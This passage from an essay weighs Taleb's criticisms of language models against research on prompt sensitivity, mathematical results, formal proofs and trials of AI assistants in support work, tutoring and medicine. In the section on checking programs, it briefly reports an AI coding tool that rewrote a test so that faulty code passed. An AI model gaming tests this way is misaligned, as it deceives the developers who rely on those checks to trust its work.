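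Brette is right about the sentences a model produces, but his point doesn't necessarily apply to the probabilities behind them. If the texts disagree, a model can split its probability between the two answers, which is a form of doubt. That doubt is lost when the program picks one answer and writes it in a confident tone. A model can also learn who believes what, so that it correctly writes both "According to Ptolemy, the Sun goes round" and "According to Copernicus, the Earth goes round" without contradiction.

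### How much the wording changes the answer

A model's reply depends on the wording of the prompt because of how the model is built: it computes the reply from that wording. Measurements suggest that the effect is smaller than the screenshots make it look. Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models on questions from six benchmarks, using twelve prompt templates. Much of the apparent sensitivity to wording came from rigid scoring methods, which counted correct answers as wrong when a model phrased them unexpectedly. Scores varied far less when another language model judged whether the meaning was right.

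A harder test is whether a model gives the same answer twice to the same wording. Kalai and colleagues' consistency check gives a rough measure of this. It raised GPT-5's abstentions by about 37 points, so the model's two answers disagreed on more than a third of the questions. For Claude Opus 4.5, the increase was about 13 points. Any study of rewording has to subtract this variation, or it will attribute chance differences to the wording. Deliberate changes of wording can also help, as stating the marking scheme did for GPT-5.

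None of this measures verbalism directly. A model that gives two different dates for the same event is guessing, but it uses "date" in the same sense both times. Testing Taleb's idea would require linked questions like the three about wars, but the published figures mostly measure simpler errors.

### The problem of induction

Around 1 March 2025 Taleb posted on X about LLMs and the problem of induction, which the philosopher David Hume raised in the eighteenth century. Logic alone doesn't guarantee that something will happen again, however many times it has happened before. Taleb's best-known illustration is a turkey that a farmer feeds for a thousand days. Each feeding gives the turkey more evidence that the farmer is kind, so the evidence is strongest just before the farmer kills the turkey for Thanksgiving.

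Hume's problem of induction applies to language models. Pietsch classifies them as entirely inductive, because training infers general relationships from examples and every answer applies those relationships to a new case. Econlib's *David Hume's Wisdom in the Age of AI* compares Hume's problem to the engineering problem of building systems that still work on cases unlike their training data. Fat tails make the problem worse. Even a model trained on accounts of every recorded war would have only those wars to generalize from, and Cirillo and Taleb estimate that their average severity understates the danger.

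But induction does not explain the mistake about Carathéodory. Hume's problem concerns what nobody has observed yet, and the names of the delegates in Berlin have been on record since 1878. Historians and insurers also face the problem, so it is not peculiar to language models.

### Results that went against expectation

Three mathematical results from 2026 are evidence that language models can do more than repeat the prevailing view. If they could only repeat it, they should do worst where it is wrong.

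In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős conjectured that the number of pairs among n points in a plane that can lie exactly one unit apart grows, at most, barely faster than n, and more slowly than n^(1+ε) for any ε above zero. The Decoder reported that an internal OpenAI model disproved this in May 2026 and that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. By July a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had refuted the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions. This long-standing conjecture in algebra gave a simple condition under which a map built from polynomials can be reversed by another such map. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026), Terence Tao noted that the counterexample is very quick to check and that brute force would have been very unlikely to find it.

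The third result concerns the work needed to multiply two large n-by-n matrices, which grows as n to some power. Over decades, researchers had lowered the known exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and many expected the final answer to be 2. The answer is 9/4, which means that doubling n multiplies the work by about 4.8, rather than 4. In October 2026 OpenAI published a method that achieves this exponent, and outside researchers have since re-proved that result. In November OpenAI added an AI-generated proof that no method can have a lower exponent, with the exponent formalized in the proof checker Lean (Andreas Maier, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, November 2026). A system that only favoured the most common statement in its training text would have given 2 as the exponent.

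These results refute the claim that such models are confined to the obvious "by construction". They are weaker evidence about ordinary chatbot answers. The companies published their successes but not how many attempts failed, so the results have the same selection problem as Taleb's screenshots, in the opposite direction. Developers can also discard wrong attempts in mathematics, because a computer can check a proof. Nor does success in mathematics mean that a model can judge how likely it is to be right. In remarks quoted in Crooked Timber's *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise*, Tao complained that "AI tools do not rate their own confidence accurately" and that this makes them less useful. The post adds that a model could report its confidence accurately and still be wrong about the answer.

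The results are even less informative about obscure facts. A mathematician or a model can in principle work out the exponent of matrix multiplication from definitions, but nobody can work out Falconer's first name or the Latin name of Saint Sassine that way. Reasoning can help with Carathéodory, since "Pasha" is a clue to which side he represented, but one has to read the treaty to learn that he was minister of public works at the time.

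## Whether only an expert can use it

On 18 February 2024 Taleb posted his "VERDICT ON ChatGPT", which began: "It is ONLY useable if you know the subject very, very well." His example was the word "bar", which is Aramaic for "son". ChatGPT had attributed it to a shift in Yiddish pronunciation. Taleb wrote that only a "connoisseur" can detect such mistakes, and he ended by asking why anyone who must already know the subject would use ChatGPT.

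Spelled out, the argument is:

1. ChatGPT makes mistakes.
2. Only someone who knows the subject very well can detect them.
3. So only such a person can use it safely.
4. Such a person already knows the answers and doesn't need it.

Taleb didn't act as if he believed that nobody has a good reason to ask ChatGPT about anything factual, although that would follow if all of this were true. In follow-up posts he wrote that he used it for condolence letters, and he passed on a cycling friend's question about whether it could make PowerPoint slides.

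The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has made a similar point about detecting errors. He said on Annie Duke's Substack that people who ask a chatbot for their own biography will find some of it true and some false, but most other readers couldn't tell which was which. He made an exception for programmers, who know how to find errors in code.

### Why an expert might want a draft

An expert still needs time to write, and ChatGPT can reduce it. Suppose an expert needs 60 minutes to write a page containing 20 factual claims. If ChatGPT produces a draft in 5 minutes and the expert checks and corrects it in 20, the page takes 25 minutes instead of 60. The draft would save time as long as checking and correcting it took less than 55 minutes.

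Two of the replies that Benzinga reproduced make this point without the arithmetic. Pierre Alex called ChatGPT a "smart typewriter" that always needs the user's own input. Kevin Rossi compared it to a not especially clever personal assistant whose work the user can correct and direct, and said this went very well in programming. Both accept that the user has to know enough to make corrections, but they think a knowledgeable user can still benefit.

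Taleb's condolence letters suggest that using ChatGPT doesn't always take expertise. He presumably knew the person who had died or the family, and could quickly tell whether a letter had the right tone. Benzinga reported that ChatGPT made up "quotations and sayings" for these letters. That could be mortifying if a grieving relative looked one up, but Taleb can delete any saying he doubts without tracing its source.

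Research mathematicians, who are experts in their subject, also use these tools. Aaron Pixton (2026), in *Large Language Models in Math*, wrote that he now used them fairly frequently for various things, but warned that their usefulness would vary greatly from one mathematician to another.

Another reply, from a user called Superbubble, agreed with Taleb. Superbubble's work requires extreme accuracy, with stiff legal penalties for mistakes, and is "far too risky" for language models. This is a stronger objection than Taleb's because it applies to experts too. Suppose each of the 20 claims in the draft has a 5 percent chance of being wrong and the expert catches nine errors in ten. Each claim then has a 0.5 percent chance of still being wrong, and the page has a 1 − 0.995²⁰ chance, or about 9.5 percent, of containing at least one error. The draft saved 35 minutes, so it is worth using only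 if a missed error costs less than about 35/0.095 minutes, or roughly six hours of work. A wrong date in a club newsletter costs less than that. An invented case in a court filing costs far more. (The sum assumes that the expert's own page would have had no errors, which is generous to the expert.)

### What a beginner can catch

A beginner might need 90 minutes to check the same draft, or 95 in all. That could still be worthwhile if writing the page from scratch would take three hours. The danger is that the beginner skips the check. If the draft makes 20 claims and each independently has a 5 percent chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. For that chance to fall below 5 percent without checking, the model could get only about one claim in 390 wrong. The 5 percent error rate per claim is an assumption, and leading models did much worse on obscure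 questions in late 2025.

A sensible beginner would check only the claims that a decision depends on. If that means five of the 20, checking them takes about 23 minutes at the same pace.

But this works only if a beginner can check a claim. Taleb's argument denies that, though his own example suggests a beginner can. Anyone who has heard of Simon bar Kokhba, who led a Jewish revolt against Rome in 132, can work out that "bar" can't have come from Yiddish, which developed many centuries later. Someone who hasn't can look up "bar mitzvah" in a good dictionary. The connoisseur's advantage is in suspecting a mistake, which Taleb did immediately, whereas a beginner would have had to decide to check a sentence that looked reasonable.

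People with no special knowledge can spot some errors. The blog post *ChatGPT makes stuff up* (2023) describes quotations that ChatGPT invented and attributed to a real book, including one from page 97, though the book has only 68 pages. A chatbot will also supply sources on request, but *Happy birthday, Wikipedia. Seriously* (2026) warns that they may not exist. A nonexistent source is among the easiest errors for a beginner to find. Noticing that a chatbot has slightly misreported a real source is much harder, because it requires reading and understanding the source.

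Expertise doesn't help people who don't check. In July 2025 the economist Tyler Cowen's blog, Marginal Revolution, published a claim whose only source was a link to ChatGPT's output. *Spreading misinformation by trusting ChatGPT* (Mann, 2025) recounts how David Barry tried to trace the claim and mostly debunked it, which took persistence more than credentials. When he asked GPT-5 about it, he got the answer that the blog post cited no primary document and that the claim should be treated as a rumour.

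A user can also check a computer program by running it. If it crashes, even a beginner can see that something is wrong. A program that runs may still do the wrong thing, which is why programmers write tests, but tests can be unreliable too. A software developer commenting on Crooked Timber described an AI tool that rewrote a test so that the test no longer worked, after which the faulty code "passed".

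### Proofs that a computer checks

Formal proof is the most demanding check available. An author writes each step of an argument in a precise language, and a program called a proof checker accepts the proof only if every step follows from the rules, whether a professor, a student or a language model wrote it. The cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein (2026) observed that people who trust proof checkers have been happy to let language models write proofs. He pointed to a model's translation of textbook proofs for HOL Light, a proof checker that has undergone unusually intense audits.

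This is an exception to Taleb's rule, since a beginner can run a proof checker. But the checker confirms only that the proof establishes the formal statement, and someone still has to confirm that the statement means what its author says it does. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If someone carelessly defined "prime" as "odd number", a proof checker would accept a two-line proof, because every even number is obviously the sum of two odd ones. Anyone can spot that mistake, but in research mathematics the definitions can be hundreds of lines long, and it takes an expert to read them.

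Mathematicians disagree about how much of this reading they should give a machine's proof. Asaf Karagila, a set theorist, refused to read a proof that ChatGPT had written in the proof checker Lean, and some readers thought this disqualified his criticism of the result. He replied in October 2026 with the post "Why I don't trust Lean code from AI" on his blog, *Blog posts from 2026*.

An author can also produce a correct proof without understanding it. If the author doesn't check the proof, a reviewer has to spend the time instead. Eric Schliesser argued on Crooked Timber that readers often can't spot a model's errors at a glance, and that as AI solves the easier problems, checking the remaining answers will get harder and more expensive. He concluded that expertise will become more valuable.

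### When the expert is wrong

Taleb's argument assumes that a connoisseur can tell a mistake from a correct answer. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra and colleagues (2026) found that connoisseurs can't always do this. They gave AI models 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. A typical one would take a leading expert up to about a day. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 right, for an average of under three dollars each.

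The researchers had at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong. When they went back to the experts who had supplied the problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' own solutions. After the experts corrected them, all of these answers proved to be right. An expert who trusted his own solution would have replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

The same tests give Taleb some support. Claude Opus made more errors than Astra, and its errors were subtle, while some of the other models' errors would have been obvious to an expert. As models improve, the remaining mistakes may be ones only a connoisseur could find, and even a connoisseur might need a worked solution for comparison. The problems were also well defined, and a model could derive the answers, which it could not do with the names Taleb asked about.

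The benchmark counts against the last step of his argument. A physicist who could do the calculation in a day has good reason to pay three dollars for an answer, even if checking it takes all morning.

### Who gains in practice

The best-known evidence against the claim that only experts can use these tools comes from customer support. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, in *Generative AI at Work* (2025), studied 5,172 support agents at a company that introduced an AI assistant in stages, and compared agents who had it with agents still waiting for it. The assistant suggested replies, which the agents could use, edit or ignore. Agents with access resolved 15 percent more problems per hour on average. The less experienced and less skilled agents improved most in both speed and quality, while the best agents became slightly faster but their quality fell a little.

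This is close to the opposite of what Taleb's verdict predicts. But the assistant had learned from the company's own conversations, including those of its best agents. The range of problems was fairly narrow, and experts had, in effect, already tested the advice on customers. Customers will also say if their software still doesn't work. Someone asking ChatGPT about Aramaic has neither expert-tested advice nor a customer to report that an answer failed.

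Tutoring shows a similar pattern. In a trial reported in *Tutor CoPilot* (2024), students whose tutors had an AI assistant were 4 percentage points more likely to master a lesson's topic. The gain was up to 9 points for students of lower-rated tutors.

Among schoolchildren using AI themselves, the stronger ones have sometimes gained more. *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial that Google's LearnLM team and the organisation Fab AI ran in Sierra Leone with 1,763 junior secondary students in 48 mathematics classes. According to the trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, 24 classes got Gemini's tutoring feature and 24 did not. Teachers of the classes that got it were asked to use it in half their weekly lessons for eight weeks, or about 12 hours. Scores rose by 0.258 standard deviations, enough to lift a student from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile. The result is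 statistically significant but imprecise, since the published p-value of 0.029 implies a plausible range of roughly 0.03 to 0.49. Stronger students gained most, according to Google DeepMind's announcement, *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026).

That gives Taleb some support, since it suggests people who know more get more out of the tool. But these were children learning school mathematics with a teacher in the room, and even the best of them didn't know the subject "very, very well".

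University students have gained from AI too. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) covered 7,200 students over three semesters and encouraged instructors to design whatever AI tools they thought would help their classes. Students did better in supervised, in-person exams, where they couldn't use AI, but their engagement and satisfaction didn't change. In a British trial with 165 school students, reported in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), expert tutors supervised Google's LearnLM and could revise each message it drafted until they would have been happy to send it themselves. Students who got this help did at least as well as those who chatted with human tutors alone, solving 66.2 percent of new problems on later topics, against 60.7 percent.

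In the British trial, someone who knew the subject read every line, which is almost exactly what Taleb's verdict requires. The trial also shows why such a person might want a chatbot. In the other studies, experts contributed less directly, by designing the tool, supplying the examples or running the class. A beginner who can't catch a chatbot's errors can still benefit from it if someone else has made the errors rarer or is there to catch them. But we can't learn from these studies how a beginner fares when alone with ChatGPT and a question about an Ottoman diplomat. The trials also measured average results, which can hide a rare mistake with serious consequences.

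### Medical school and Wikipedia

By August 2025 Taleb was more hopeful about beginners. In a post that U.Today reported, he wrote that even if AI could not yet replace doctors, "it may still replace medical school, particularly for autodidacts" (people who teach themselves). He added that it "remains more educational than operational".

This is hard to reconcile with his 2024 verdict. People teaching themselves medicine don't yet know it very well, so by his earlier rule they shouldn't use a chatbot. He may have changed his mind because the models had improved a great deal by then.

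He may also have meant that a student has time to discover a mistake. A student who learns a wrong fact about a drug will probably come across the drug again in a textbook or practice question, but a doctor who acts on it may harm a patient before finding the mistake. The two posts are then compatible if "useable" in the first meant fit to act on. The distinction is reasonable, but it depends on the student also reading something other than the chatbot. Medical school also includes years of supervised work with patients, which a chatbot can't provide.

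About two-thirds of American doctors actively use OpenEvidence, a chatbot for clinicians, to look into puzzling symptoms, drug interactions and guidelines, according to AInauten's *What happens when medical students rely on AI*, a summary of an opinion piece by Simar Bajaj and Joseph Sakran. Those doctors are the knowledgeable users Taleb had in mind, and they evidently see a reason to use it. Bajaj and Sakran worry more about trainees. They argue that a doctor who has forgotten how to reason through a case can recover the skill, but one who never learned may not. If they are right, AI is riskier in education than in operational use, which is the opposite of Taleb's view.

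His March 2026 remark that Wikipedia is a victim of AI fits the verdict better. He was pointing to a fall in readership, even for stable mathematical topics, where there is little news to send readers elsewhere. Many beginners would check a chatbot's answer on Wikipedia, which depends on volunteers, some of whom start out as readers. AI Productivity adds that editors now have to find and remove AI-written contributions with subtle errors and invented citations.

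So far the damage to the articles looks limited. Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs*, estimated that language models had affected about 1 percent of the content in certain categories. Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales doesn't trust AI enough to let it edit articles directly. He said in June 2026 that newer models hallucinate less but that the problem was still "very, very bad" (Kitson, 2026, *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says*). His caution matters to anyone who checks ChatGPT against Wikipedia, because the check is of little use if a chatbot wrote both.
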